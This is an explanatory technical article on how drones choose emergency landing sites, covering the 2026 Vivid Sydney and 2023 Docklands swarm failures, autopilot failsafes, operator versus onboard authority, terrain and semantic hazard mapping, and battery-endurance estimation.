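# Autonomous landing-site selection on drones and the override of operators under communication delay

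## When a drone has to land somewhere nobody planned

In autonomous landing-site selection, software aboard a drone chooses where to land when the flight cannot end where planned. This is needed when the battery runs low, a component fails or the radio connection to the ground drops out. It raises the question of whether the software or the operator should have authority, because a person on the ground may be sending commands at the same moment, and those commands may be based on outdated pictures. Many drones have no such software and fall back on much simpler rules. An accident in Sydney in 2026 shows what can happen when a drone follows those rules.

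On the evening of 25 May 2026, about 1,000 drones took off from Cockle Bay, in Sydney Harbour, for a light show at the Vivid Sydney festival. During the show 89 of them came down, 83 in the water and six on a boardwalk, according to reports collected in Inavate's *Vivid Sydney drone show suspended after technical fault sends drones into harbour* (2026). Nobody was injured. Skymagic, the British company that flew the show, blamed an "unforeseen change in the radio frequency" in a statement to SBS News (*The 'anomaly' that derailed Vivid Sydney's biggest-ever drone show*). The company said the change made some drones less accurate in fixing their position, and those drones began to land. Others reached the geofence, a virtual boundary around the show, where their motors shut down and they fell into the harbour.

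The pilots also sent a stop command that left the fleet hovering, took some time to assess it, and then ordered the unaffected drones home, according to the company's statement in Bored Panda's *Sydney Drone Show Disaster Caught On Video As Nearly 90 Drones Plummet*. So most of the fleet returned on the pilots' command, while the drones in trouble came down under stored rules.

So far, the radio explanation comes only from Skymagic. *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash sends drones falling* (The Nightly, 2026) reported that the company was still investigating what it called outside interference. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), the national accident investigator, listed the accident under both "collision with terrain" and "data link" and expected to publish its final report in the last quarter of the year (ATSB, 2026).

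Skymagic's account does not suggest that the drones compared the harbour with other landing sites. A common landing response brings the aircraft down wherever it is, which over a harbour means into the water. The organisers had prepared for this by keeping spectators back from the water's edge, as DroneXL (2026) noted, so the result was tolerable. A delivery drone over a suburb has no similar empty area beneath it.

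### The parts of a drone system

A similar accident three years earlier has a much fuller public record. On 14 July 2023, at a show over Melbourne's Docklands, 427 of 500 drones ended up in the water after the swarm encountered winds of more than twice the aircraft's published limit. The ATSB's investigation report, *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (RPA stands for remotely piloted aircraft), describes each part of the system, and most of these parts have a counterpart on any small drone.

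The flight controller is the onboard computer that reads the sensors many times a second and adjusts the motors to keep the aircraft level and on its path. The basic sensors measure motion, height and, through a satellite receiver, position. More expensive aircraft add cameras or laser rangefinders that can detect obstacles. The Docklands drones had no obstacle sensors. They flew about a metre and a half apart and avoided one another only by keeping to their set positions and timing.

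That takes better positioning than a satellite receiver can supply alone, since its error is several metres. A second, stationary receiver on the ground calculates corrections that reduce the error to centimetres, and the drones receive them over the ground network. A radio problem can therefore make the drones' positions less accurate by interrupting the corrections. The investigators will have to establish whether the Vivid fleet failed this way.

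The battery limits how long a drone has to find a landing site. Each Docklands drone carried 42.56 watt-hours, enough to hover for about 26 minutes or fly a show of 16 to 18 minutes. A drone held up only by its rotors cannot glide for a while after losing power, as a fixed-wing drone can, so its battery has to last until it lands.

The control station is on the ground, and at Docklands it was a laptop with its own Wi-Fi network. The command link is the radio, cellular or satellite connection that carries commands up to the aircraft and status and video down. A lost link is a break in that connection long enough that the aircraft switches to a stored procedure.

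The operator is the person who is responsible for the flight and can send it commands. Accident reports usually call this person the remote pilot and use "operator" for the company. At a drone show, the operator does very little flying. The ground station loads a program into each aircraft in advance, and the pilots then monitor the flight paths, as Ingenia's *How do drone displays work?* explains. The Docklands operator could still order one drone or all of them to hover, return or land. A hand controller allowed manual flight and had a switch that cut the motors.

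Manual control matters most when the equipment has already failed. In *Improving Safety*, Romberger (2018), chief pilot of a drone-training company, warned that mismatched software versions can force a pilot to fly the aircraft back manually, possibly without satellite positioning.

### The usual failsafes

A failsafe is a stored response that a drone carries out when a fault occurs or a threshold is crossed. Common failsafes are hovering, landing in place and return-to-home, which means flying back to the take-off point and landing.

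Hovering, returning home and landing in place each depend on something still working. Hovering gives more time but drains the battery, and holding position requires a usable position estimate. Return-to-home leads to ground that somebody has already checked, but the aircraft needs to know where it is and where home is, and it needs enough charge and a clear path to get there. At Docklands the procedures reserved return-to-home for single drones or small groups, because 500 aircraft without obstacle sensors, all heading for the same patch of wharf, would probably have collided. Landing in place requires the least, which is why it so often comes last in the sequence, but the drone comes down on whatever ground is below it.

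PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, ranks its responses to faults by severity. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* lists them from a warning through hovering, returning, landing and stopping the motors to flight termination, which switches off all control and can release a parachute. If two faults occur together, PX4 uses the more severe response. For example, if the owner has set the aircraft to return when it loses contact with the hand controller and to land when it loses contact with the ground station, it will land if it loses contact with both.

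The order follows from what each response protects. Return-to-home is meant to save the aircraft, while cutting the motors at a geofence sacrifices the aircraft to protect people on the other side.

Several kinds of event can trigger a failsafe in PX4:

- the battery falls below a stored level, or the estimated flying time left shrinks to the time needed to get home;
- the hand controller or the ground station has been silent for a set number of seconds;
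- the aircraft crosses its geofence;
- the position estimate becomes too poor to trust.

Losing position, the last of these, can rule out the remedies for the others. An aircraft that loses its position while flying a stored mission will try to return. If it has no valid global position, it tries an ordinary landing, and if it has no position estimate at all, it descends. ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, responds similarly to a low battery. If its position estimate is too poor for a return, it lands, according to ArduPilot's *Battery Failsafe*.

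Both systems let the operator take back control. By default, a drone running PX4 hovers for a few seconds before most failsafe actions so that the operator can notice and cancel them. Moving the control sticks during that pause has no effect; the operator has to select another flight mode. Changing mode also returns control in ArduPilot. These overrides depend on an operator who is watching, has a working link and can respond within seconds.

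When the link goes silent, the aircraft cannot tell at once whether the interruption is brief or lasting. Until the timeout expires, a PX4 aircraft under manual control keeps flying on the last stick position it received, so the PX4 documentation recommends a short timeout. It also suggests that the hover before the failsafe might last longer on long-range flights, so that a brief dropout does not send the aircraft home.

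### Whether, where and how

An emergency landing involves three separate decisions: whether to land now, where to land, and how to fly the descent. The operator, a fixed rule, or software that analyzes the scene can determine any of them.

| Decision | Operator | Fixed rule | Software that reasons about the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to land now | Calls off the flight after seeing errors on the screen | Lands when the battery reaches a set level | Weighs the fault, the wind and the remaining charge against the risk of flying on |
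| Where to land | Picks a field from the map or the video | Goes straight down, home, or to the nearest stored landing point | Compares the patches of ground within reach |
| How to fly the descent | Flies it with the hand controller | Sinks at a set rate until touchdown | Shifts or breaks off the approach if someone walks underneath |

A single flight can combine operator decisions, software choices and fixed rules. An operator might decide that a drone must come down, leave the choice of field to the software, and have the drone follow a fixed rule for the last few metres. At Vivid, the pilots decided when the healthy drones should stop performing, and the flight controllers flew them to a stored home point. For a drone that shut down at the geofence, one rule determined when, where and how it came down, because it fell immediately from where it was.

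The decisions also allow different amounts of time. An operator may have a minute or more to consider whether a flight should continue, but a gusty descent needs corrections several times a second, and a person working through delayed video cannot supply them. So it would be odd to assign all three decisions as a package, and an argument for letting the aircraft fly its own descent does not show that it should also decide when to land.

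The decisions about when to land, where to land and how to descend depend on one another. A late decision to land leaves fewer sites to choose from, because the drone has used charge that could have carried it somewhere better. A badly chosen site can then leave it no good way down.

Luis Mejias and Jonathan Roberts start from the Vivid failure in *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* (2026). They describe an aircraft that has to find possible landing places among people, vehicles and buildings, work out which carries the lowest risk, and get there, perhaps with a damaged airframe or in bad weather. They point out that the safest site is not always the closest. None of the usual failsafes can take this into account. Even a rule that sends the aircraft to the nearest of several stored landing points only compares distances, so it cannot detect that a market has opened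 on one of them since the operator stored it.

### Automatic and autonomous

An automatic system follows a stored rule, while an autonomous one works out a new course of action when no plan covers the situation. EASA's *What is the difference between autonomous and automatic drone?* (2020), a short explanation from the European Union's aviation safety agency, distinguishes the two by how they handle events their programs do not cover: an automatic drone needs a pilot to step in, while an autonomous drone has to cope without one.

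Everyday usage is much looser. Unmanned Aerial Online (2026) complained that "autonomous" on a specification sheet can mean anything from flying between waypoints to making mission-level decisions under pressure. The ATSB's Docklands report also uses the word loosely, describing swarm flights as conducted autonomously although each drone followed a list of timed waypoints and would fall back on a list of failsafes. In the stricter sense, those drones were automatic, and adding more failsafes would not have made them autonomous.

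The word "autonomous" is more useful when applied to a decision than to a whole aircraft. A drone may begin its descent automatically, when its battery falls to a preset level, and then choose its landing site autonomously, by comparing stretches of ground that nobody has surveyed. The comparison still follows a program, but the program doesn't specify in advance which site to choose.

Being able to decide is also different from being allowed to. The standards body ASTM International defines an autonomous entity as one that "can, and has the authority to" determine a new course of action, as quoted in Imibo's *Autonomous Operations Basics*. Software that picks out an excellent field might have to wait for the operator's approval, or it might have permission to go there at once. Over a slow link, having to wait can change where the drone comes down.

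### What each side knows

The Docklands flight shows why neither the operator nor the drones are the obvious choice to trust. While setting up, the operator noticed a moored boat beside the launch area with a mast about 15 metres tall, which the drones could not have detected. The operator had the drones' route raised by 11 metres and moved 2 metres to the left.

The operator was also missing wind information that the control software had. In the last 40 minutes before launch, the crew measured winds of 12 to 14 knots at ground level, under the aircraft's limit of 15.6, but the wind was far stronger higher up. The software calculated its speed from the drones' bank angles and motor speeds and showed it in a corner of the laptop screen, with no alarm. The operator did not know the display existed. A hover command got through more than a minute after the first position errors. An earlier attempt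 had failed because the operator had not selected any aircraft to receive it. Within another minute, the laptop had lost contact with almost 400 drones. Some were hovering as ordered, while others were already trying to return or land under their own failsafes.

Those drones had plenty of battery left and a ground station close by. When the operator is far away, on a satellite or cellular link, latency matters too. Latency is the time a message takes to cross the link in one direction. The video is already that old when it reaches the screen, and the reply takes about as long to get back, plus the time the operator spends thinking. In those seconds a car can pull into an empty parking space. The drone's camera will show the car, but the operator may know that the flat green field beside it is a flooded paddock, or that the school next door is about to let out.

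The aircraft has the more current view, but the operator may know things that no sensor aboard can detect, so either may have good reason to overrule the other. In a machine override, the aircraft's software refuses, changes or replaces a command from the operator. In an operator override, the operator cancels or disables an automatic action or protection. The battery limits how long they can take to agree, because a drone that hovers while waiting for an answer uses charge it needs to reach the better site.

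## How the aircraft judges the ground below it

Before software can choose a landing site, it needs a hazard map, which is a grid of the ground with an estimate in each cell of how dangerous it is to land there. A candidate site is an area on the map that is large and safe enough to consider. The estimates can come from the shape of the ground or from labels such as "grass" and "vehicle". Engineers developed the shape-based method first, and it is good at finding boulders and steep banks. Because it can easily mistake a pond for a field, several systems from 2025 and 2026 label the ground, although labelling is prone to different errors.

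### From pictures to a grid of heights

A lidar measures distance directly by timing laser pulses that bounce back from the ground. It works in the dark, but it adds weight and uses power, so many small drones rely on cameras. One picture gives no scale, because a pebble close to the lens can look the same as a boulder far below. Two pictures from slightly different positions solve the problem. The same stone falls on a different pixel in each, and this shift, the disparity, shrinks with distance. For two cameras side by side:

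depth = focal length × distance between the cameras ÷ disparity

The depth error caused by a given disparity error grows with the square of the depth, so a disparity error of a quarter of a pixel matters little near the ground and a lot higher up. With the same pair of cameras, a drone at 40 metres has about sixteen times the depth error it has at 10 metres.

A drone with a single camera can take the two pictures one after the other as it moves, a technique called structure from motion. It then has to work out how far it travelled between them. Schoppmann, Proença and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Resolution Elevation Mapping and Safe Landing Site Detection*, did this with a downward camera, motion sensors and a laser rangefinder. They had future Mars helicopters in mind, since the first, *Ingenuity*, assumed flat and level ground.

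The software sorts the measured points into an elevation grid with one height per cell. A single depth picture is noisy and has gaps where a surface is shiny, featureless or hidden, so the grid combines many of them. Schoppmann and colleagues update each cell with a Kalman filter, a weighted average that favours whichever height is more certain:

new height = (stored height × measurement variance + measured height × stored variance) ÷ (stored variance + measurement variance)

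Variance is the square of the typical error. Suppose a cell holds a height of 20 cm with a typical error of 4 cm, and a picture taken from lower down gives 10 cm with a typical error of 2 cm. The variances are 16 and 4, so the new height is (20 × 4 + 10 × 16) ÷ 20 = 12 cm, and the typical error drops to about 1.8 cm.

A cell with few measurements stays uncertain, and low confidence rules out a site even if the ground there looks level. Proença, Delaune and Brockers (2022), in *Optimizing Terrain Mapping and Landing Site Detection for Autonomous UAVs*, later gave the map a fuller model of its own uncertainty and used it, along with roughness, to pick the safest spot. (UAV, for unmanned aerial vehicle, is the research literature's usual word for a drone.)

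Altitude limits how fine the grid can be. The camera in the 2021 flight tests took images 640 pixels wide with a 110-degree view, so one pixel covered about 2 cm of ground from 5 metres up and would cover about 22 cm from 50 metres. The map therefore has several layers. The coarsest holds the overall heights and the finer ones hold corrections. The software adds each measurement only down to the finest layer its pixel size supports.

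### Slope and roughness

To measure the slope of a patch, the software can fit a flat plane to the heights of its cells:

z = ax + by + c

Here x and y give a cell's position, z is the height of the plane there, and a and b are how steeply the plane rises to the east and to the north. The best fit is the plane with the smallest total of squared height differences from the cells. Its slope equals the angle between the vertical and the plane's normal, the line at right angles to it:

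slope = arctan √(a² + b²)

Roughness is whatever the plane fails to fit. If e is the height difference between a cell and the plane (the residual), then for n cells:

roughness = √((e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) ÷ n)

In *Evidence-Based Landing Site Selection and Vison-Based Landing for UAVs in Unstructured Environments*, Sajjadi, Panerati and colleagues (2026) calculate both the slope and the flatness of the ground from a fitted plane.

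In this example, nine cells, each 20 cm wide, cover ground that rises 2 cm per cell towards the east. A stone in the middle cell stands 18 cm above the slope. The table gives each cell's height in centimetres, with the height of the fitted plane in brackets.

| | West | Centre | East |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0 (2) | 2 (4) | 4 (6) |
| Centre | 0 (2) | 20 (4) | 4 (6) |
| South | 0 (2) | 2 (4) | 4 (6) |

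The plane rises 2 cm over 20 cm, so a is 0.1, b is 0 and the slope is 5.7 degrees. Eight cells lie 2 cm below the plane and the stone sticks out 16 cm above it, so the roughness is √((8 × 4 + 256) ÷ 9), or 5.7 cm. With limits of 10 degrees and 10 cm, this patch would pass despite the stone, because the roughness averages the stone's large residual with eight small ones. A separate test for obstacle height, which uses the largest residual instead of the average, would reject it.

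If the stone is in the north-east corner instead, the fitted plane tips up towards it. The estimated slope is 16 degrees, although the ground slopes less than 6, and the roughness falls to 4.5 cm. The patch now fails because of its estimated slope, when the actual hazard is the stone. Schoppmann and colleagues measure slope and detect rocks separately, using the coarsest layer of the map for slope and the finer ones for rocks.

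The last test is whether the safe patch is wide enough. For every safe cell, the software calculates the distance to the nearest unsafe one (a distance transform). The cell with the largest value is the centre of the widest circle that fits, and that circle has to be bigger than the drone. Sajjadi and colleagues required a radius of 55 cm for an aircraft about 95 cm across, which leaves 7 or 8 cm to spare on each side. They treat this as a fixed condition, so the software rejects a patch that is too small, however strong the evidence that it is level.

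### Adding up the scores

Software can reject a cell that fails any one test, or it can score each hazard and add up the scores. Mittal, Valada and Burgard (2018) add the scores in *Vision-based Autonomous Landing in Catastrophe-Struck Environments*. Their drone lands on collapsed buildings and carries a radar that can detect the heartbeat and breathing of people under the rubble. The radar's antenna has to touch the surface to work well.

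The fuller version of the system, by Mittal, Mohan and colleagues (2019), in *Vision-Based Autonomous UAV Navigation and Landing for Urban Search and Rescue*, calculates four scores for each pixel of a stereo depth picture:

- depth confidence, which falls with the square of the distance;
- flatness, which is the distance in the picture to the nearest sharp jump in depth;
- steepness, which is exp(−θ² ÷ (2 × 15²)), where θ is the slope in degrees and 15 is the steepest the drone can safely land on;
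- energy, which favours sites close to the drone.

The software rescales the scores and adds them, weighting depth confidence at 0.15, flatness at 0.35, steepness at 0.4 and energy at 0.1. In the field tests, a pixel became a candidate landing site if its total was above 0.7 and the flat circle around it was larger than the drone's outline.

Because the formula adds the scores, a good one can make up for a bad one. A 15-degree slope has a steepness score of 0.61, so a pixel with perfect scores for everything else totals 0.84 and passes comfortably. A slope of almost 25 degrees, about ten degrees steeper than the drone can tolerate, can still reach the 0.7 needed to pass. Few pixels will have perfect scores for everything else, but the formula has no separate cut-off for slope, and a safer design would add one.

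The weights are also a matter of judgement. *NEUROSYMLAND* (2026) criticises landing systems in general for relying on handmade cost maps, thresholds and rankings, which lack a common way to express what the surroundings mean. Still, a handmade formula is easy to inspect, and the slope problem above took only a few lines of arithmetic to find.

Mittal and colleagues tested the system in a simulated city and for five days at a German rescue training centre with fire- and earthquake-damaged buildings. In a comparison with three earlier methods, theirs chose the tops of rubble piles, where the radar has to go, while the others often chose roads. The comparison consists of example pictures, with no count of good and bad choices, so it supports the claim that the method finds small level spots in debris but gives little indication of how often it gets one wrong.

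In the same system, the operator picks the site from a list of candidates in a planned landing, and the aircraft picks it in an emergency. The software first merges neighbouring candidates, because a long list of nearly identical spots would slow the operator down.

### How small a rock the grid can show

Schoppmann and colleagues measured how often their map missed rocks in simulated flights at 5 to 6 metres over gently sloping ground. Rocks covered a fifth of the surface, and the map's cells were 6 cm wide. The map showed every rock at least 30 cm across, about 93% of those 20 cm across, and about a third of those 10 cm across.

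Widening the required safe area by 10 cm on every side made the software less likely to mark bad ground as safe, which is the dangerous kind of error. The rate of this error fell from 0.5% to 0.003% for 20 cm rocks, but was still 44% for the smallest rocks. The wider margin also reduced the share of the map that the software classified correctly from 87.5% to about 80%, because it marked more good ground as hazardous. For a landing system, the wider margin is usually worthwhile, but less so when the drone has only enough battery to reach a few places.

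They then flew a real drone 5 metres above a rock field at walking pace and processed the pictures afterwards. They detected every rock with cells of 3 or 6 cm, but only 59% of the smallest rocks (roughly 28 to 44 cm across) with cells of 20 cm. In both tests, detection began to fail when a rock was less than about three cells wide.

From 50 metres, with the same camera, a cell cannot usefully be smaller than about 22 cm, so under the three-cell requirement an object less than about 65 cm across may not show up. A drone can choose a promising area from high up, but it has to come lower to find out whether the area is clear. If it isn't, the drone has used battery charge on the descent and may have to climb again.

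### What height leaves out

In one of the rescue-centre scenes, Mittal and colleagues' software found landing sites on the roof of a bus. That may be fine for their purpose, but on a working street the bus could drive off, and a height map doesn't show whether a flat surface is a bus roof or a concrete slab.

Water is harder to predict. Its shiny surface often leaves gaps in the depth map, and the confidence test may reject a pond for lack of data. But if floating leaves or ripples give the cameras something to match between images, the aircraft mistakes the pond for exceptionally flat ground. A dense crop causes a similar error because an overhead camera measures the top of the plants, which can be level enough to pass while the soil is a metre further down.

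A height map can show a person standing beside the landing spot if the drone is low enough, but it can't show that the person might walk across that spot. *Onboard Lightweight LLM Reasoning for Human-Aware Safe UAV Navigation* (2026) measured how this limitation affects landings when a person is walking unpredictably near the pad. A planner that used only depth landed on target and stayed at least a metre from the person in 34% of 50 trials.

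The experiment also included a small language model, which read automatic captions of the camera pictures and set safety margins for the planner. When the model was used on its own, success fell to 6% because invented or badly formed answers disrupted the planner. Success rose to 96% when the model could look up relevant information and had to answer in a fixed format. Because the target was known in advance, the experiment tested the approach to a site more than the choice between sites.

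### Labels for every pixel

Semantic segmentation is a more common way to identify what is on the ground. A neural network labels each pixel in the picture as, for example, road, grass or person, and the software assigns a risk to each label.

de la Torre-Vanegas, Soriano-García and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Based Risk Aware Emergency Landing for UAVs in Complex Urban Environments*, put grass at 0, vegetation at 1, and vehicles and pedestrians at 4. The software then spreads each risk outwards, so that the ground around a person also becomes risky, and looks for a spot that combines low risk with a short distance. It averages its choice over several frames. The drone descends only while it has stayed close to the chosen spot for long enough, and otherwise holds its height.

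Testing this over a real crowd would be dangerous, so the experiment used recorded drone video. A simulated aircraft moved within the footage and received the part of the picture that a real camera would have captured. The experiment used four urban scenes, with 100 trials for each configuration. On moving video, the method succeeded in 90% to 100% of trials, depending on the scene, while landing at random spots succeeded in 45% to 66%. The method took about 15 to 17 seconds per landing, compared with 6 or 7 for the random choice.

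A landing counted as a success here if no high-risk pixel lay within half a metre of the landing point, which is a thin margin around a pedestrian. In the most crowded scene, a fifth of the method's landings had something high-risk within one metre. Random landing is also a weak baseline, since no sensible operator would choose a site at random.

The scoring had another weakness: the network that chose the sites also supplied the labels used to score them. De la Torre-Vanegas and colleagues checked this on one video with hand-drawn labels and got the same success rate, 98%, which is reassuring for that scene. However, the tests used recorded footage, in which people cannot react to a descending drone, and the researchers leave tests on real aircraft to future work.

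Gross, Greiner and colleagues (2026), in *SafeLand*, flew a drone with a downward camera and a small height sensor. A neural network labels the picture, and the software projects the labels onto the ground at true scale and looks for a circle of grass or gravel with a radius of at least 3 metres. It keeps checking during the descent. If a person walks into the site when the drone is below 5 metres, the drone waits five seconds, then climbs and looks for another site if the person is still there. Below 2 metres it commits to landing, partly because the network was trained on few pictures taken that close to the ground.

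Sixty flights took place at industrial, urban and rural sites, from heights of 25 to 100 metres, with up to three people deliberately getting in the way. The drone landed in 57 of them. The other three ended in aborted landings after communication trouble between the flight controller and the onboard computer. The network never missed a person, but it twice detected one who was not there, which delayed the landing.

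This is the strongest field evidence among these systems, but 60 flights are too few to establish a very low failure rate. Even if a person had been in the landing zone on every flight, zero misses in 60 would still be consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 5% per flight, at 95% confidence. A further 200 simulated landings all succeeded, but the simulator supplied perfect labels, so those runs tested the landing logic but not the network.

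The network recognises some classes much better than others. The usual measure divides the area where the network's label and the true class overlap by the total area that either covers. Gross and colleagues report 93% for road and 89% for grass, but 70% for people, 39% for the general class "obstacle" and 2% for bicycles, which were rare in the data. The network can score low on an object and still detect it, for example if it finds a person but draws the outline inaccurately. A score as low as 2%, however, suggests that it hardly recognises bicycles.

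The network can only use labels it has learned, so it may label an unfamiliar object, such as a tarpaulin or a collapsed tent, as whatever that object most resembles. Poor light removes the colour and texture that the labels depend on, and even ordinary changes in light can make the labels vary from frame to frame. Lidar would still measure the shape of the tent in the dark, which is a reason to use both kinds of data. *Safe Landing Zones Detection Using Aerial Imagery for Autonomous UAV Navigation* (Abdollahzadeh, 2025) combines colour with depth, flatness and inclination to give each pixel a safety level, and separately predicts where moving objects will go next.

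Semantic systems can also lose information that the older method had. The *SafeLand* projection assumes flat ground, so a grassy embankment and a lawn get the same label and score. The developers acknowledge this limitation and suggest modelling the local slope.

### Evidence from many frames

A label or slope estimate that changes from one frame to the next is a poor basis for a landing, so each system keeps a record across frames. Its designers must decide what to discard from that record and how quickly.

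de la Torre-Vanegas and colleagues store the highest risk ever seen at each point and never lower it during the landing. A stretch of road stays dangerous after the car has gone, which is sensible, because another car may follow. The price is that a single false detection blocks a good site for the rest of the landing. The *SafeLand* map forgets quickly, giving the latest estimate a weight of 0.9 and the old map 0.1. It makes an exception for people, who stay on the map until the network sees something else in the same place. That exception is how the two imaginary people could disappear and let the drone land.

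Sajjadi and colleagues use probability instead. Each candidate site starts with a 50% belief that it is safe. Before each new frame, the software moves the belief slightly back towards 50%, to allow for change:

predicted belief = 0.95 × old belief + 0.05 × (1 − old belief)

It then applies Bayes' rule. If L₁ is how likely the new measurements would be at a safe site, and L₀ how likely they would be at an unsafe one:

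new belief = L₁ × predicted belief ÷ (L₁ × predicted belief + L₀ × (1 − predicted belief))

Suppose the first two frames are each twice as likely at a safe site as at an unsafe one. The drone's estimate of the probability that the site is safe rises from 50% to 67% after the first frame and to 79% after the second, above the 75% needed to select it. If the third frame shows a possible obstacle and is four times as likely at an unsafe site, the estimate falls to 44%. A brief glitch can therefore delay a landing, but a site has to look safe repeatedly before the drone goes there.

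The software assumes that each frame is fresh evidence, which is a weakness. It updates ten times a second, and in a tenth of a second a hovering drone sees almost the same scene from almost the same place. If glare makes a puddle look like concrete in one frame, it probably will in the next, and the estimated probability of the wrong answer will still rise. Accumulating frames removes random noise, but the drone needs a different viewpoint or a different sensor to correct a lasting mistake.

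The tests took place in a simulated warehouse and an indoor laboratory, where a motion-capture system supplied the drone's position. The belief stabilized while the single-frame estimates fluctuated. Sajjadi and colleagues give no success rate and leave wind and moving obstacles to future work.

### Language models and satellite pictures

Some dangers depend on the time of day. A flat, open school playground may be a reasonable place to land at midnight but a dangerous one at ten on a weekday morning. In *A Multimodal Large Language Model-Driven Framework for Context-Aware UAV Emergency Landing*, Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to account for this with multimodal language models, which accept pictures as well as text.

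One system uses images taken by satellite or aeroplane, so it can consider places that the drone's camera has not captured. A segmentation network first proposes open areas. A language model then inspects a close-up of each area, rejects the unsuitable ones, and ranks the rest using the time, the weather, landing rules and map data about nearby schools, petrol stations and power lines.

Even in the first step, labels can fail in unfamiliar conditions. On satellite images of Nanjing, the network labelled dense forest as soil because the coarser images had smoothed away the texture of the trees. The close-up inspection is meant to catch such errors. Human annotators accepted only 57% of the sites proposed in the first step in Potsdam and 63% in Nanjing.

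The five models given the inspection test differed mainly in how cautious they were. In Potsdam, 97% of the sites that Claude Opus 4.6 accepted were good, but it accepted only 51% of the good sites. For Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, the figures were 83% and 77%. A cautious model suits a drone with many fields in reach, but if there are only two, rejecting a good one could be as harmful as accepting a bad one. Newer releases have since replaced several of these models, so the exact scores will go out of date sooner than the trade-off.

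In the ranking test, Hua and colleagues gave Doubao 200 questions with four sites each. It correctly identified both the best and the worst site in 68% of the Potsdam questions and 67% of the Nanjing questions. It made a serious error, calling the best site unsuitable or the worst one suitable, in 11% of the questions for Potsdam and 8% for Nanjing. Without the map data, correct answers fell to 40% for Potsdam and 44% for Nanjing, and serious errors rose to more than a quarter. Much of the model's apparent visual judgement therefore came from map data about what was nearby.

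Most of the errors involved subtle clues about time or context, such as a note that a square was empty at 5 a.m. Leaving out 80 such questions, 40% of the test, lowers the error rate to 5%. The developers present this as a sign of reliability in typical conditions, but handling such context is the main reason for using a language model.

Delay is the other obstacle. These models run on remote servers, which a drone cannot reach once it has lost its link. Satellite pictures also cannot show recent changes, such as a van that parked ten minutes ago. Hua and colleagues suggest preparing a regional risk map in advance, which seems a more realistic use of the models. The slow model would mark schools and scenic spots before take-off, and the onboard camera would look for recent changes.

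### Wires and false heights

Almost every method in this section can miss power lines. A cable is a few centimetres thick at most, while a grid with 6 cm cells reliably detects only objects at least about 18 cm wide. Each cell also stores only one height, a weighted average of its measurements. If a few measurements hit the wire and many hit the grass under it, that average will be close to the height of the grass.

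Labels do not help much with wires. *SafeLand* has no wire class among its 20, so a wire would have to be labelled "obstacle", one of the weakest classes. The flat-ground projection would also put the wire in the wrong place, because it treats a cable eight metres up as a line on the ground. The most dependable remedy is probably a stored map of power lines, as long as somebody keeps it up to date and the drone can locate itself accurately enough to use it.

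A wrong height reading is more serious because other checks depend on it. In a system like *SafeLand*, the height sets the scale of the whole map. If the drone is 20 metres up but the software puts it at 30, a clearing with a 2-metre radius appears to have a 3-metre radius and passes the size test. If the software puts it at 2 metres, the drone stops checking for people while it is still far above them. If the software detects touchdown by height alone, a false reading of zero could stop the motors in the air.

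The label scores and rock-detection rates assume that the height is right, so they would not reveal an error in it. The flight controller in *SafeLand* combines the height sensor with satellite positioning and motion sensors, so one bad reading should not determine the result by itself. How well that works depends on how the software handles disagreements between the sensors. A drone in controlled flight cannot suddenly go from 20 metres to 2, and software can check for such a jump before acting on the reading.

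## How far the battery will take it

A good field on the hazard map is no use if the battery runs out on the way there. The software therefore needs the usable flight time, which is the estimated time the aircraft can stay in controlled flight on the battery left:

usable flight time = usable energy ÷ power

A sensor can measure the power the motors are drawing now, but the software has to estimate both how much energy is left and how much power the rest of the flight will take.

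### State of charge and voltage

The state of charge is the share of a full charge that remains, from 100% down to 0%. A "smart" battery calculates it by adding up the current that flows in and out:

state of charge now = state of charge at the start − charge drawn ÷ capacity

Counting charge alone cannot correct a wrong starting value. *DJI Matrice 210* (2019), a report from Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, describes how some batteries registered a tiny false current during long storage and counted it as charge. When their owners recharged them, charging stopped at a displayed 100% before the batteries were full. At Tilbury Docks in September 2018, a drone took off showing 100% at 22.5 volts, although a full battery of that type has 26.3. About six minutes later the display still showed 77%, but the voltage had dropped to about 18 and the software began an automatic landing.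 The motors stopped within seconds, while the drone was 20 metres above a cordoned-off road.

The voltage warning at Tilbury was correct but came too late. A battery's voltage falls slowly for most of a flight and then steeply. *Performance of Two Battery Prognostic Applications used by Two Octocopters*, a NASA report by Hogge, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), puts the start of the steep fall at about 90% discharged. The AAIB found that in two other crashes with the same cause, the drones lost power 17 seconds and less than 2.5 seconds after their automatic landings began.

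Voltage also drops whenever the motors work harder:

voltage under load = resting voltage − current × internal resistance

A hard climb can briefly lower a healthy battery's voltage enough to make it look nearly empty. The drop also speeds up the discharge, because the battery must supply more current for the same power. To deliver 200 watts, it supplies 12.5 amps at 16 volts but 14.3 amps at 14 volts. A single voltage threshold accounts for neither effect. Ten Harmsel, Olson and Atkins (2016) argue in *Emergency Flight Planning for an Energy-Constrained Multicopter* that a proper low-energy trigger should reflect the current the remaining flight will draw, including the effects of wind and temperature.

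Hogge and colleagues combine the two measurements. A model of the battery predicts its voltage, and a Kalman filter, the same kind of weighted correction that elevation maps use, adjusts the estimated charge when the measured voltage differs from the prediction. The software then simulates the rest of the discharge under the expected load and takes the time until the charge reaches 20% as the remaining flying time. They found that a simple electrical model was less precise than a more detailed chemical one, but that errors in its settings affected it less.

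Low voltage also limits how fast the motors can turn. *Battery-Aware Predictive Trajectory Planning and Control for Multirotors Under Disturbances* (2026) includes this limit in simulated flights through disturbed air, so the planner can avoid routes that need more thrust than the battery can support. For electric passenger aircraft, *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Lithium-Ion Battery Power Capability for eVTOL Aircraft* (2025) calculates that the maximum safe power falls during the flight and falls further if the aircraft still has a long cruise before landing. The battery may therefore hold enough energy to reach a distant site but be unable to supply enough power to land there.

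### Temperature, ageing and reserve

Cold slows the chemistry in a battery and reduces its performance. After the 2018 crashes, the drone's manufacturer, DJI, added a safeguard to ensure the batteries were above 16°C before take-off. Heat also changes the voltage. Hogge and colleagues had fitted their models to discharges at room temperature, and the predictions matched best on days near that temperature. On one warm flight, the battery warmed from about 31°C to 43°C. The team had to correct the models by hand for groups of warm and cool days, which is a weakness in software meant to handle an unplanned flight.

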